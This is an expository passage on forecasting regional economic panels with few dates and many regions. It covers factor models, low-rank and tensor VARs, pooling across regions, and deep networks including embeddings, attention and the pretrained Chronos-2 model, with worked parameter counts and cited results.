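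Hahn, Kuersteiner and Mazzocco (2015), in *Estimation with Aggregate Shocks*, reach a similar conclusion for economic models of households and firms. In one of their examples, as the number of households grows, the average return across households at one date converges to that date's aggregate shock, not to the long-run mean return. They also state that in a linear panel with aggregate shocks the effective sample size is T, not N × T.

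Their simulations combine cross-sections of 2,500, 5,000 or 10,000 people with aggregate series of 25, 50 or 100 periods. The true persistence of the aggregate shock is 0.75. The average estimate was 0.700 with 25 periods and about 0.735 with 100, and the number of people made no difference. The design partly guarantees this result, because the persistence estimate comes from the aggregate series. But the simulations still show the size of the bias, which was about 0.05 with 25 periods, even with 10,000 people per cross-section.

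### How fast factor estimates improve

In practice the forecaster knows neither the factor nor the loadings. The usual way to estimate them is principal components, which finds the few series and loadings that together account for the most variation in the panel. Bai (2003), in *Inferential Theory for Factor Models of Large Dimensions*, derived how quickly these estimates improve when both N and T are large. Bai and Ng (2021), in *Approximate Factor Models with Weaker Loadings*, extended the results to factors that affect regions less strongly.

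For a strong factor, one that affects a substantial share of all regions, the rates are:

- The error in the factor's value at one date shrinks like 1/√N.
- The error in a region's loading shrinks like 1/√T.
- The error in the common component, which is the loading times the factor, shrinks at the slower of these two rates.

The first rate requires T to be large enough relative to N. Averaged over dates, the squared error in the factor is of order 1/N + 1/T². With 300 regions and 60 dates, these terms are 0.0033 and 0.0003, so the factor's accuracy is limited mainly by the number of regions. The common component's accuracy is limited mainly by the 60 dates available to estimate each loading. These figures are only orders of magnitude because they omit constants that depend on the data.

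The short history matters more when a factor affects few regions. Bai and Ng measure a factor's strength by a number α between 0 and 1, where the sum of squared loadings grows like N^α. The average squared error in the factor is then of order

1/N^α + (N^(1−α)/T)²

With α = 0.5, the factor might affect about 17 of 300 regions, as an oil price might affect oil-producing districts. The two terms are then 0.058 and 0.083. With 3,000 regions and the same 60 dates, the first term falls to 0.018 and the second rises to 0.83, because most of the added regions contribute noise and hardly any information about the factor. Bai and Ng therefore require longer histories when loadings are weaker.

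*Eigenvalue tests for the number of latent factors in short panels* (Fortin, Gagliardini and Scaillet, 2022) considers a fixed number of dates and a growing number of regions. In this setting, principal components are guaranteed to recover the factors, whatever path they follow, only if the idiosyncratic errors, averaged across regions, have the same variance at every date and no correlation over time. Regional data often violate both conditions. The effects of a factory closing can last for years, and local shocks may be larger during a crisis. Greater idiosyncratic variance in one quarter gives that quarter too much weight in the estimated factor, and adding regions does not remove the distortion. With a strong factor and 60 dates the distortion may be small, since the corresponding term in Bai and Ng's formula is 1/T².

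### When a shared shock looks like influence

A joint model that omits a common factor can show links between regions that do not influence each other. *Granger Causality Testing in High-Dimensional VARs* (2019) describes this problem in terms of Granger causality, where one series' past helps predict another given the other information in the model. If the model omits a third series that drives both, one can appear to cause the other.

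For example, suppose Leeds and Bradford both have a loading of 1 on the factor above, and their idiosyncratic components do not carry over from one quarter to the next. Neither city affects the other, yet a regression of growth in Leeds on last quarter's growth in both cities gives each lag a coefficient of 0.25, because each is a noisy measurement of the factor. With the lags of 300 such regions, each coefficient would be about 0.0025, and every region would seem to have a weak influence on Leeds.

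These links can still improve forecasts. With known coefficients, the MSFE for Leeds is 1.72 using only its own lag, 1.63 using both cities and 1.44 using all 300. But estimating 300 coefficients from 59 rows would add enough error to wipe out the gain. The lagged national average carries almost the same information and needs only one coefficient. Even if last quarter's factor were measured exactly, the MSFE would still be 1.44, of which 0.44 comes from the next national shock.

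*Density-valued VAR Models with Latent Factors* (Matsuda and Haddad, 2026) tests how removing factors changes the links a model detects. Its application uses about 343,000 Covid tests from 20 Brazilian regions over 114 weeks. For each region and week, Matsuda and Haddad estimated the whole distribution of a measure of viral load and summarised it in 15 numbers. Their model combines latent factors, which represent nationwide epidemic waves, with a VAR for lagged links between regions.

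They first simulated panels of the same size with five factors. When the simulated regions had no links, the method falsely detected many if it removed too few factors, and almost none once it removed about five. With 30 strong links, the method still found most of them after removing five or more factors, and few of its detections were false. When the links were half as strong, it found only some of them.

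The results on the Covid data were less clear. Over the full 114 weeks the method found few links, and under one setting those found with two or three factors mostly disappeared with five or more. When Matsuda and Haddad excluded the first 28 weeks, they found a substantial network, with links running from the north towards south-eastern cities, but only if they removed many factors and pulled each region's distribution only weakly towards the national one. They chose this specification after comparing the results, so the network is weaker evidence of regional spread than the simulations are of the method. The tests also assess links, not forecast accuracy.

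### Removing the factors and adding outside data

Subtracting each date's national average does not fully remove a factor when loadings differ. If the average loading is 1, a region with a loading of 1.5 is left with 0.5 times the factor. Bai (2009) notes more generally that separate constants for each region or each date cannot remove such a factor.

*FNETS* (Barigozzi, Cho and Owens, 2022) first estimates the factors, then fits a sparse VAR, in which most coefficients are zero, to what remains. It forecasts the common and idiosyncratic parts separately and adds the results. In a panel of stock volatility with N = 46 and T = 252, a VAR fitted without first removing the factors showed no meaningful sparse pattern of links. The method's theoretical guarantees require both N and T to grow, so they offer less assurance for 300 regions and 60 quarters.

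A simpler option is to include averages across regions as predictors. Pesaran proposed this approach in 2006, and *Panels with Nonstationary Multifactor Error Structures* describes it as a way to approximate unobserved factors without estimating them by principal components. The lagged national average in Pesaran and colleagues' house-price equation has a similar role. Using an average as a predictor, rather than subtracting it, allows its coefficient to differ by region, but estimating each coefficient again requires a long enough regional history.

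Data from outside the panel can supply some of the missing dates. Hahn and colleagues recommend combining the cross-section with a long aggregate series. In the one-factor example, a national series of 200 quarters would reduce the standard error of φ from 0.086 to 0.047, provided the factor behaved the same way before the panel began.

Measured causes of the shock, such as rainfall, can help because rainfall varies between districts within a season, so a panel contains more evidence about its effect than about an unexplained national shock. This evidence matters for crop yields, where a model can rank districts correctly and still miss the bad years. If rainfall has a correlation of 0.1 across 300 districts and the remaining errors have a correlation of 0.3, the effective number of districts for estimating a common rainfall effect is about 30. The forecaster must also know or be able to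 predict the rainfall when making the forecast.

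## Theory: low-rank structure across regions and lags

A low-rank restriction lets every region influence every other without giving each pair its own coefficients. It replaces the 360,000 lag coefficients of the 300-region VAR with a few thousand numbers that describe patterns common to many regions. In a panel of 60 quarters, this reduction is not enough on its own, because each pattern assigns a weight to each of the 300 regions and the forecaster has only 56 usable dates to learn those weights from.

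### A three-way table of coefficients

The lag coefficients of a VAR form a three-way table, indexed by the region being predicted, the region whose past helps predict it, and the lag. For example, the entry for Reading, London and lag two is the effect of London's growth on Reading's growth two quarters later.

Reduced-rank regression puts the four lag tables side by side to form one table of 300 rows and 1,200 columns, then builds that table from R patterns. This means the forecaster compresses the 1,200 lagged values into R indices, each a weighted sum, and every region responds to those indices with its own sensitivities. With R = 5, the model has 6,000 index weights and 1,500 regional sensitivities, or 7,500 numbers in all.

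The indices resemble latent factors estimated by principal components, but reduced-rank regression estimates the indices that best predict the next quarter. A few regions that tend to move first can therefore dominate an index even if they account for little of the total variation.

The CP decomposition (short for canonical polyadic) also restricts the lag direction. It writes the coefficient for responding region i, predicting region j and lag k as

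Σ aᵣ(i) × bᵣ(j) × cᵣ(k), summed over components r = 1 to R

Here bᵣ(j) is region j's weight in the index, cᵣ(k) is the weight on lag k, and aᵣ(i) is region i's response. Suppose one component represents booms that start in London. If London's weight is 0.5, the weight on the second lag is 0.8 and Reading's response is 0.5, the component adds 0.2 to the coefficient on London's second lag in Reading's equation. If Leeds's response is 0.1, it adds 0.04 to the same coefficient in Leeds's equation. All regions respond to a component with the same timing, so a boom that reaches Reading after one quarter and Leeds after three needs at least two components.

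In *Large Bayesian Tensor VARs with Stochastic Volatility*, Chan and Qi (2024) give the parameter count as (2N + p)R, or 3,020 in the example with R = 5. They point out that a reduced-rank VAR restricts the table along only one of its three directions.

The Tucker decomposition allows a different number of patterns in each direction and connects them through a small core table. In *Improving time series estimation and prediction via transfer learning*, Lin, Zhu and Li (2025) interpret the patterns as three kinds of factor. The response factors summarise the predictable part of the series, the predictor factors contain all the past information that helps to predict it, and the temporal factors summarise the lags. A London index can affect southern regions quickly and northern ones slowly through different entries in the core, while a CP model would have to repeat the London weights in a second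 component.

| Restriction | Formula | Numbers to estimate, N = 300 and p = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | N²p | 360,000 |
| Reduced rank, R = 5 | (N + Np)R | 7,500 |
| CP, R = 5 | (2N + p)R | 3,020 |
| Tucker, ranks 5, 5 and 2 | 5N + 5N + 2p + 50 | 3,058 |

### Fewer parameters than observations, but too few dates

The rank-5 CP model has 3,020 parameters and is fitted to 16,800 target values, so by that count it is not over-parameterised. But the 300 targets in each quarter share the same lagged inputs, so the panel contains only 56 different sets of inputs from which to learn the weights in each index.

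When a component's lag weights are fixed, its index is a weighted sum of 300 series, with one value in each of 56 quarters. Because there are more weights than quarters, some choice of weights will produce any sequence of 56 values, barring exact dependence among the inputs. Least squares can therefore make the five indices match the five largest common movements in the outcomes, including unforeseeable national shocks. The fitted values are then exactly those of the first five principal components of the outcomes. As in the unrestricted VAR, many sets of weights fit equally well but give different forecasts for quarter 61.

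Li and Zheng (2025), in *Tensor Stochastic Regression for High-dimensional Time Series via CP Decomposition*, bound the error of a least-squares CP model when T is at least of the order of R(2N + p). In the example, R(2N + p) is 3,020 quarters, or 755 years, which is more than 50 times the 56 rows available. This comparison indicates only the scale of the shortfall because the condition contains an unspecified constant. Cai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Interpretable Autoregressive Model for High-Dimensional Tensor-Valued Time Series*, derive a similar condition for a model with separate response and predictor indices, and acknowledge that real applications may not meet it.

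Adding regions makes the condition harder to meet. A 301st region adds only ten parameters to the rank-5 CP model, but it also raises the required number of dates by ten. Even where the theorem holds, its bound on the average squared prediction error per region is proportional to R(2N + p)/(NT). With many regions this is close to 2R/T, which only a lower rank or a longer history can reduce.

The results also assume stationary series, constant coefficients, shocks that are independent over time and not heavy-tailed, and a unique CP decomposition. The results apply to the best-fitting coefficients, which the usual algorithm may not find. That algorithm updates one set of weights at a time while holding the others fixed, and Li and Zheng leave its convergence as an open problem.

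The bound still holds when shocks are correlated across regions, but it is much looser. It increases with the largest variance that any weighted sum of the regional shocks can have when the squared weights add up to 1. For 300 regions whose shocks each have variance 1, this maximum is 1 if the shocks are independent and about 91 (1 + 299 × 0.3) if every pair has a correlation of 0.3.

Setting most of the weights to zero can reduce the number of dates needed. Li and Zheng's theorem for this sparse version replaces 2N + p with s times a logarithm, where s is the product of the numbers of non-zero weights in the three directions. If each of five components has non-zero weights for three responding regions, three predicting regions and two lags, the required T is of the order of 1,000. With ten responding regions, ten predicting regions and four lags in each component, it is about 17,000, which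 is more than the condition without sparsity requires. Chan and Qi instead use a Bayesian prior that pulls poorly determined weights towards preset values. The forecaster can also fix the index weights in advance, as Pesaran and colleagues did with their regional and national averages.

### Forecasts from low-rank models

When the series have a natural cross-classification, the model can also use fewer weights. If the 300 series were employment in 15 industries in each of 20 regions, a component could use separate weights for regions and industries. Each index would then have 35 weights instead of 300, fewer than the 56 dates, and a rank-5 model would have 370 parameters in total.

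Li and Zheng tested a model of this kind on monthly readings of seven air pollutants at 12 monitoring stations in Taiwan from 2005 to 2017. Treating each combination of station, pollutant and calendar month as a separate series gives N = 1,008 and T = 13 years. An unrestricted VAR with one lag would have over a million coefficients, while their rank-11 CP model has 693 parameters. Its overall forecast error for 2017 was 31.8, compared with 33.9 for a Tucker model, 35.6 for a reduced-rank VAR and 36.3 for the lasso, which penalises the absolute size of coefficients and sets many to zero. The CP model had the smallest error at nine of the 12 stations.

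This panel is even shorter relative to its width than the 300-region example, and T is far below what the theorem requires. A low-rank model can evidently be useful outside the theorem's range, but there was only one test year, and the comparison did not include a forecast that repeated the previous year's values. The sparse CP model had the largest error, 36.6, which suggests that predictive information was spread across many stations and months.

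Chan and Qi's evidence covers more test dates but comes from a panel in which T exceeds N. They used about 220 quarters of data on 40 US economic series, from 1969 to early 2024, and tested forecasts from 2010 onwards. Their benchmark was a Bayesian VAR with the Minnesota prior, a standard prior that pulls the coefficients towards a simple model. One quarter ahead, a rank-1 CP model's root mean squared error was 35% lower than the benchmark's for GDP, 32% lower for unemployment and 3% higher for consumer prices. The test period includes the pandemic, and a few extreme quarters can dominate squared errors for GDP and unemployment.

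In another test, Li and Zheng used 112 monthly series to predict 179 quarterly ones, with T = 220. Their CP model's overall error was 10.6, compared with 11.7 for a reduced-rank regression and 14.5 for the lasso. The inputs came from the same quarter as the outcomes, so the model estimated current values rather than forecasting future ones. The test covered only the four quarters of 2022.

These applications offer little guidance on which rank to use. Li and Zheng chose 40 for the US data by comparing errors over the four quarters of 2021. Chan and Qi found that raising the rank from 1 to 10 increased the error for GDP by 12% and reduced it for consumer prices by 11%, so the best rank differed between series in the same panel. In the 300-region example, reserving 12 quarters to choose the rank would leave only 44 rows for fitting.

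### Own history and neighbours

In a low-rank VAR, the part of a region's growth outside the few response patterns is noise. This rules out separate persistence in every region, a very common form of predictability. Suppose half of each region's deviation from average growth carries over to the next quarter, and regions do not affect each other. The table of coefficients then has 0.5 in all 300 diagonal positions and zeros elsewhere. A global model can represent this table with a single number, but the table has rank 300, and the best rank-5 approximation captures only 1.7% of the sum of squared coefficients.

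Dependence on a few neighbours causes the same difficulty. Suppose the 300 regions form a ring and each responds equally to the regions on either side. A rank-5 table can capture at most 3.3% of the sum of squares, and capturing 90% would take a rank of about 180. Forecasts may suffer less than these figures suggest, because neighbours' growth also reflects national movements that a few indices can track. But the model would miss a purely local boom spreading from one region to the next.

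A low-rank plus sparse model adds a second table, with mostly zero entries, to the low-rank one. The low-rank table represents broad patterns, and the sparse table can hold the effects of each region's own lags and links between neighbours. In a regional panel, the forecaster often knows where the nonzero entries belong and can include each region's own lags and an average of its neighbours directly. Cai and colleagues consider the harder case where the positions are unknown, and use a lasso penalty to select them.

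Their application shows how much low rank alone can miss. It uses 503 months of ocean temperatures at seven depths and 2,091 locations in the Pacific, so N = 14,637 and T = 503. The last 53 months were for testing. All the models used one lag.

| Model | Mean squared forecast error | Mean absolute forecast error |
|---|---|---|
| Tucker | 0.440 | 0.409 |
| CP | 0.373 | 0.384 |
| Cai and colleagues' low-rank model | 0.361 | 0.375 |
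| Lasso, without low rank | 0.272 | 0.320 |
| Low rank plus sparse | 0.271 | 0.216 |

On squared error, the lasso did as well as the combined model and much better than the purely low-rank models. On absolute error, the combined model was clearly best. Ocean temperatures persist locally and spread to adjacent water, so the advantage of the sparse coefficients is plausible. However, the comparison does not include a model that uses only each location's own lags, so it cannot separate local persistence from links between locations.

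The links that such a model finds are much less reliable than its forecasts. Cai and colleagues simulated 512 series over 1,000 dates, with 150 non-zero entries in the sparse table. At the setting they used for the ocean data, the method found 60% of the non-zero entries but also flagged 25% of the zero entries, or about 131,000 false links. These errors arise partly because the same coefficient can often belong to either table, so their error bound includes a term that does not shrink as T grows. This ambiguity matters less for forecasting, because the forecast uses only the sum of the two tables.

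### Regions that share a few transition matrices

Low-rank structure can also describe how regions' own dynamics resemble one another. Suppose each region has five series, such as house prices, rents, wages, employment and building permits. A one-lag VAR for one region has a transition matrix of 25 coefficients. Estimating a separate matrix for each of 300 regions means fitting 7,500 coefficients, five per equation.

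The simplest way to share information is to write each region's matrix as a common matrix plus a deviation, and to penalise large deviations. The forecaster minimises the sum of squared errors plus λ times the sum of squared deviations. This is another form of partial pooling. In the earlier one-coefficient model, it gives the same weights as before if λ equals the noise variance divided by the variance of the slopes.

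Modi, Faradonbeh and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Learning of Linear Time-Invariant Dynamical Systems*, assume instead that the differences between regions follow a few patterns. Each region's matrix is a weighted sum of k common matrices:

Aᵢ = βᵢ(1)W₁ + βᵢ(2)W₂ + … + βᵢ(k)Wₖ

The forecaster estimates the common matrices W and the weights β from all regions together. One matrix might describe places where wages drive house prices, and another might describe places where building does. With k = 3, the 300 regions need 75 parameters for the common matrices and 900 for the weights, a total of 975 instead of 7,500. Each region's forecast still uses only its own series, so this model does not capture spillovers such as those from London to Reading.

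Leaving out constants and logarithms, the average squared error in a region's matrix is of the order of

k/T + kd²/(NT)

where d is the number of series per region. Separate estimation has an error of order d²/T. The first term comes from estimating each region's k weights, for which only that region's history is informative. The second comes from the common matrices, which the forecaster learns from all N regions. With k = 3, d = 5, N = 300 and T = 60, the terms are 0.050 and 0.004, compared with 0.417 for separate estimation. Going to 3,000 regions would reduce the total only from 0.054 to 0.050. Shocks common to many regions would probably make the second term larger.

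Modi and colleagues conclude that sharing helps most when k is smaller than both d² and N, so the gain is limited when each region has only one series. For example, with four own lags per region, using two common lag profiles would only reduce the number of coefficients from 1,200 to 608.

Real regions will not fit the pattern exactly. If each matrix also has a deviation Dᵢ that the common matrices cannot represent, the bound gains a term proportional to the average squared size of these deviations. Sharing still beats separate estimation if that average, multiplied by a factor κ, is below about d²/T. As with pooling, the longer the histories, the less regions can differ before separate estimation becomes the better choice. The factor κ reflects how unevenly the data vary across regions and across combinations of their series. It grows with T when shocks never fade, so the method suits growth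 rates better than price levels.

The simulations match this condition well. Modi and colleagues generated up to 200 systems with 25 series each, 200 dates and ten common matrices. When the systems followed the assumed structure, joint estimation gave the expected improvement over separate least squares. They then added deviations with an average squared size of about 6.25, twice d²/T (3.1). When every system deviated, joint estimation did worse than separate estimation. When the share of deviating systems fell as more systems were added, to 27% or 7% with 200 systems, joint estimation improved again, although this took more systems when they had permanent shocks. The simulations measure errors in the coefficients and do not compare the two methods' forecasts.

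The number of common matrices, k, was relatively easy to choose in this setting. With 50 systems and 250 dates, Modi and colleagues increased k until the validation error stopped falling noticeably. In all ten runs this gave the true value of ten or slightly more. Using too many matrices did little harm, but using too few could increase the error substantially. With 60 dates, the validation error would be much noisier.

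### Borrowing patterns from other countries

Lin and colleagues take patterns from countries with longer records and apply them to 20 quarterly economic variables for Japan. The longest series has 276 observations and the shortest has 87, so a standard VAR could use only 87 quarters. The same variables are available for nine other countries, with 216 usable quarters for the United States.

Tucker models fitted to each country had overlapping response factors, and all ten countries shared a three-dimensional set of response patterns. The predictor and temporal factors were also similar across countries. The method first estimates the common patterns from the nine source countries, then uses Japanese data to estimate how those patterns interact in Japan. The countries' records need not start or end at the same time.

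A VAR for 20 variables with four lags has 1,600 coefficients, while a Tucker model with three response, three predictor and two temporal patterns has 146 parameters, of which 128 describe the patterns and 18 form the core. If the patterns come from the other countries' data, only the 18 core parameters have to be estimated from Japan's 87 quarters. Lin and colleagues report significantly better forecasts for the Japanese variables.

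The transfer relies on variables in one country corresponding to variables in another. Japanese inflation corresponds to American inflation, but no Japanese city corresponds to Leeds, so a forecaster cannot take the weights for 300 English districts from foreign data. Lag profiles can still transfer, as can relationships between wages, rents and house prices within a region. Lin and colleagues also assume that shocks are independent across countries, which is false in a global recession.

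## How deep networks share parameters and latent factors across regions

Deep networks differ in how much data from other regions enters each forecast, ranging from designs in which regions share only parameters to designs in which every region's history can affect every forecast. The parameter counts below are for the example of 300 regions, 60 quarters and four lags, with hidden layers of 64 nodes.

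### A global network with a vector for each region

A global network applies one function to each region's own lags:

forecast for region i = f(last four values of region i; θ)

It has 385 parameters θ, however many regions there are. Many networks add a short list of numbers for each region, vᵢ, as a further input:

forecast for region i = f(last four values of region i, vᵢ; θ)

Training adjusts the vectors together with θ. Deep-learning papers call these vectors embeddings, and language models use similar ones for words. Eight numbers per region add 2,400 parameters, and the hidden layer needs another 512 weights to use them as inputs, so the total is 3,297. Each additional region adds eight parameters.

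The vector for Leeds does not change over time, so it adds a fixed, Leeds-specific bias to each hidden node. In a linear model, this would only shift every Leeds forecast by the same amount. In a nonlinear network, it also affects which nodes are active for given lags, so growth can carry over more strongly in Leeds than in Bradford. The network can therefore distinguish the two cities without a longer window.

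The Leeds vector has eight numbers, more than the five parameters of a local autoregression, and only the 56 Leeds examples provide direct evidence about it. In Montero-Manso and Hyndman's bound, the complexity term for a plain global network falls towards zero as the number of regions grows, but with an eight-number vector for each region it approaches 1.78.

The vector identifies the region and the lags help to identify the date, so a flexible network can learn a separate response to each combination. It can therefore memorise the 56 outcomes, even though the vector's eight numbers could not store them alone. Butera, De Felice and colleagues (2024), in *On the Regularization of Learnable Embeddings for Time Series Forecasting*, call this kind of over-fitting co-adaptation. The vectors end up serving only as identifiers, and the shared layers come to depend on their exact values.

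An experiment with four sets of Californian traffic sensors shows how strong that dependence can be. The sets contain between 170 and 883 sensors, each with roughly 17,000 to 28,000 readings. Butera and colleagues trained a network on three sets, reset the vectors to their initial values and applied the network to the fourth. When the fourth set was the largest one, the mean absolute error was 57.4, or 34.2 if they had randomly zeroed vector entries during the original training. After they froze the shared layers and fitted new vectors to two weeks of data, the errors fell to 25.8 and 25.5 respectively. A forecaster could use the same procedure for a district newly created by a boundary change, although it would have far fewer readings.

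They also compared six ways of restraining the vectors, with three architectures on six panels, each of which has a few hundred series and thousands of dates. The last column gives the average reduction in error relative to the same networks with unrestrained vectors.

| Method | Effect on the vectors | Error reduction |
|---|---|---|
| L2 penalty | Penalises the sum of squared entries | 0.45% |
| L1 penalty | Penalises the sum of absolute entries | 0.58% |
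| Clustering | Penalises distance from a learned group centre | 0.67% |
| Dropout | Sets random entries to zero during training | 0.94% |
| Forgetting | Resets all vectors at intervals early in training | 0.95% |
| Variational | Draws each vector from its own normal distribution and penalises departures from a standard one | 1.21% |

The L2 penalty is closely related to partial pooling. If each region's vector entered the forecast linearly and a zero vector gave the common forecast, the penalty would pull each region's forecast towards the common one. Clustering pulls it towards a group instead. The three most effective methods all change the vectors during training, so the shared layers can't depend on their exact values. The gains are small, but these panels have long histories. In a panel of 60 quarters, each vector is estimated from much less data, so the choice of regularisation method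 may matter more.

It can be better to regularise only the vectors. On 207 Los Angeles traffic sensors with about 34,000 readings each, dropout on the vectors alone reduced over-fitting, while regularising the whole network made forecasts worse. In the 300-region example, the shared layers have 897 parameters and are trained on 16,800 examples, so they need less regularisation than the vectors.

### Networks built on latent factors

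A latent-factor network gives each region loadings on a few common series and uses a network to generate or forecast those series. Wang, Smola and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Factors for Forecasting*, generate them with a recurrent network, which passes a list of hidden values from each date to the next. As Benidis and colleagues explain, it uses the same weights at every date, so a longer history adds no parameters. The model is

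gₖ(t) = recurrent network k, applied to the inputs up to date t

value for region i = wᵢ(1)g₁(t) + … + wᵢ(K)g_K(t) + rᵢ(t)

Here gₖ is a factor, wᵢ(k) is region i's loading on it and rᵢ is a local random part. The local part can be noise whose variance changes over time, a state-space model that tracks the region's level, trend and seasonality, or a Gaussian process (a probability distribution over curves). Wang and colleagues used the noise version with ten factors in their main tests. With two inputs, a recurrent network of that size has about 11,000 weights, and each region adds ten loadings.

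The case for splitting series into global and local parts rests on a theorem about exchangeable series, whose joint probability stays the same when their labels are shuffled. Any collection of such series can be written as a global series plus local series that are independent of one another once the global series is known. Regions are not exchangeable, because some are closer together than others, as Leeds is closer to Bradford than to Plymouth. A second theorem covers series in nested groups, such as districts within states, but neither theorem covers a boom that spreads from one district to the next.

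The factors also cannot respond by themselves to an unexpected slump when their inputs are calendar features, such as the hour and day of the week in one of the paper's experiments. The slump can affect the next forecast only if the forecaster refits the model or uses a local part that tracks recent values. This matters less for electricity use, which follows a strong daily cycle, than for house-price growth. The main tests used only 168 hourly readings per series, fewer time points than the 370 series in the electricity data, but those readings still covered seven daily cycles.

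Sen, Yu and Dhillon (2019), in *Think Globally, Act Locally*, estimate the factors from the panel itself. Their model, DeepGLO, writes the panel Y as approximately FX, where F holds each region's loadings and X holds the value of each factor at each date. It minimises

average squared error of FX + λ × average squared error in forecasting X from its own past

Unlike principal components, this favours factors that a network can forecast. Training alternates between updating the network and updating F and X. The network is a temporal convolutional network, which slides the same small sets of weights along the time axis. The method forecasts the panel by forecasting X and multiplying it by F.

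A second network then takes this factor forecast as an input alongside the region's own past values. Sen and colleagues call this network local, but all series share its parameters, so it is a global model in the terms used here. It can correct the factor forecast where a region has persistent movements of its own.

With five factors, F contains 1,500 numbers and X contains 300. If ordinary 64-node networks replaced the two convolutional ones, the whole model would have 2,634 parameters, and each further region would add five. The network that forecasts the factors would have only 5 × 56 = 280 examples, and adding regions would not give it more. The number of factors also has to suit the panel. Sen and colleagues used 64 for 963 traffic series with 10,392 dates, and 256 for 115,084 Wikipedia series with 747 dates, but in a panel of 60 quarters, 60 factors can reproduce every value exactly.

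Nguyen and Quanz (2021), in *Temporal Latent Auto-Encoder*, object that DeepGLO allows only linear relationships between regions and factors, and that its alternating training has no guarantee of convergence. They also point out that Deep Factors has no easy way to compute the factors from the observed series. Their model replaces F with two networks and trains everything together:

x(t) = encoder(values of all regions at date t)

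forecast of x(t+1) = recurrent network(x(t), x(t−1), …)

forecast for all regions = decoder(forecast of x(t+1))

The encoder compresses 300 regional values into a few latent values, x(t), and the decoder turns the latent forecast back into 300 regional forecasts. The loss adds the errors in the regional values to λ times the errors in the latent forecasts. When a slump begins, the encoder can include it in x(t) immediately, without refitting.

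This flexibility requires many more parameters. With five latent series and one hidden layer each, the encoder and decoder have 39,473 parameters before counting the recurrent network, and each region adds 129. In tests on 963 traffic series over thousands of hours, Nguyen and Quanz found that accuracy fell sharply when λ was close to zero, while raising the number of latent series from 2 to 32 helped only slightly. Their recurrent network used windows of 194 hourly observations, more than three times as many time steps as a panel of 60 quarters contains, and accuracy improved as they trained on longer stretches of up to 582 hours.

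### Mixing regions directly

The dense joint network described at the start has no latent factors, and each additional region adds 321 parameters. Later designs avoid this growth by applying the same weights to every region or pair of regions.

A graph network combines a region's values with those of its neighbours:

new values for region i = activation(A × own values + B × average of neighbours' values + bias)

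All regions share the tables A and B. A network that takes four of a region's own lags and four lags of its neighbours' average has 641 parameters, whether there are 300 regions or 3,000. Stacking such layers lets a region's forecast use information from its neighbours' neighbours. Pesaran and colleagues' house-price equation, which includes an average over areas within 100 miles, is similar to this design but simpler and linear.

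If the links between 300 regions are unknown, a separate weight for each ordered pair of different regions would require 89,700 parameters. The network can instead compute each weight from the two regions' vectors, for example as their dot product. With eight-number vectors, this takes only 2,400 parameters and limits the matrix of weights to a rank of at most eight before any further transformation.

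Epstein, Sadhwani and Giesecke (2025), in *A Set-Sequence Model for Time Series*, replace the neighbours with a summary of all units:

F(t) = ρ(average over regions of φ(recent values of region i))

All regions share the networks φ and ρ. A sequence network then forecasts each region from its own history and F(t). If φ and ρ returned their inputs unchanged, F(t) would be a national average, so the method is a learned version of adding that average as a predictor. The method has a fixed number of parameters and accepts a different number of regions at each forecast, whereas a matrix factorisation needs new loadings for every new region.

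In a simulation of 1,000 loans over 100 time steps, Epstein and colleagues checked whether the summary tracked the hidden factor behind defaults. In one layer, the summary's correlation with the factor rose from 0.35 when the network was given 20 loans to 0.95 when it was given all 1,000. This agrees with the theory that more regions help to measure a factor's current value. However, the summary treats regions as interchangeable, so it cannot give London a special influence on Reading unless the inputs identify the two places.

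Attention replaces the simple average with a weighted one and recomputes the weights for every forecast. From each region's current hidden values, the network calculates a query, a key and a value, which are lists of d numbers. For region i,

weight on region j = exp(queryᵢ · keyⱼ / √d), divided by the sum of these terms over all regions

and the output is the weighted average of the values. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products, so regions whose keys match Reading's query count most in the result for Reading. With d = 64, the tables that produce the queries, keys, values and final output contain 16,384 weights, regardless of N. The number of pairs still grows with N². With 1,000 units, Epstein and colleagues' attention version took 3.3 times as long to train as the version with simple averages and used 3.5 times as much memory.

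| Design | Other regions' data in the forecast | Parameters, N = 300 | Added per region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global network | None | 385 | 0 |
| Global network with vectors | None | 3,297 | 8 |
| Simplified DeepGLO, five factors | Through the factors | 2,634 | 5 |
| Auto-encoder, without its recurrent network | Through the latent series | 39,473 | 129 |
| Dense joint network | All regions | 96,364 | 321 |
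| Graph network, known neighbours | Neighbours | 641 | 0 |
| One attention layer, without input and output layers | All regions | 16,384 | 0 |

The shortage of dates remains even when the parameter count is fixed. An attention network, like the low-rank VAR, has only 56 different sets of inputs to learn from. The graph network has more varied inputs because neighbours' averages differ from region to region.

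### Chronos-2: sharing without retraining

A pretrained forecaster avoids estimating its parameters from the short panel. Most such models use one series at a time. Of the ten that Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2025), in *Chronos-2*, compared, only three could forecast several series jointly. Their own model, Chronos-2, has 120 million parameters and produces a forecast in five steps:

1. It subtracts each series' historical mean, divides by its standard deviation and applies a transformation that compresses extreme values.
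2. It cuts each series into patches, which are blocks of consecutive dates. A small network turns each patch into a list of numbers, using markers for the position in time and for missing values. The dates to be forecast also get patches, with the unknown values marked as missing.
3. Time attention combines information across the patches of one series. The forecast patch for Reading can draw on Reading's earlier patches.
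4. Group attention combines information across series at the same patch position. Reading's latest patch can draw on London's latest patch.
5. After many alternations of steps 3 and 4, an output layer turns the forecast patches into 21 quantiles for each future date, which the model converts back to the original units.

The two kinds of attention work together when one region leads another. Suppose London booms in an earlier patch than the one being forecast for Reading. Time attention can carry information about the boom to London's later patches, and group attention can carry it from there to Reading. If a patch covered 16 quarters, a panel of 60 quarters would have only four historical patches per region.

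In Chronos-2, the user controls the sharing by giving each series a group number. The model turns these numbers into a mask that blocks attention between different groups. It works as a global model if every region has its own number, and as a joint model if all 300 have the same one. Group attention has no information about the order of the series, so listing Leeds before or after Bradford makes no difference.

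None of this changes the 120 million parameters. Adding Bradford to the group changes the queries, keys and values used to compute the Leeds forecast, just as adding a region changes a national average but not its formula. This is called in-context learning. Partial pooling also applies a fixed rule to all the histories, and group attention could approximate such a rule if doing so lowered the pretraining loss.

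Pretraining for this purpose relied entirely on synthetic panels. Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026), in *Chronos-2*, an extended version of the earlier report, describe generating separate series and then linking them. Some links act at the same date, through random linear mixtures or small neural networks, while others act with a delay, through recurrent networks or VARs with randomly chosen links. Because the links differ from panel to panel, the model has to infer them from the histories it receives rather than memorise one set.

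The model therefore uses the 60 quarters as evidence about the current panel, not to train a new network. But it learned how series move together from the generators' synthetic panels. If national slumps in the real panel last much longer than shared movements in the synthetic ones, one or two slumps in the history may do little to correct the forecast.

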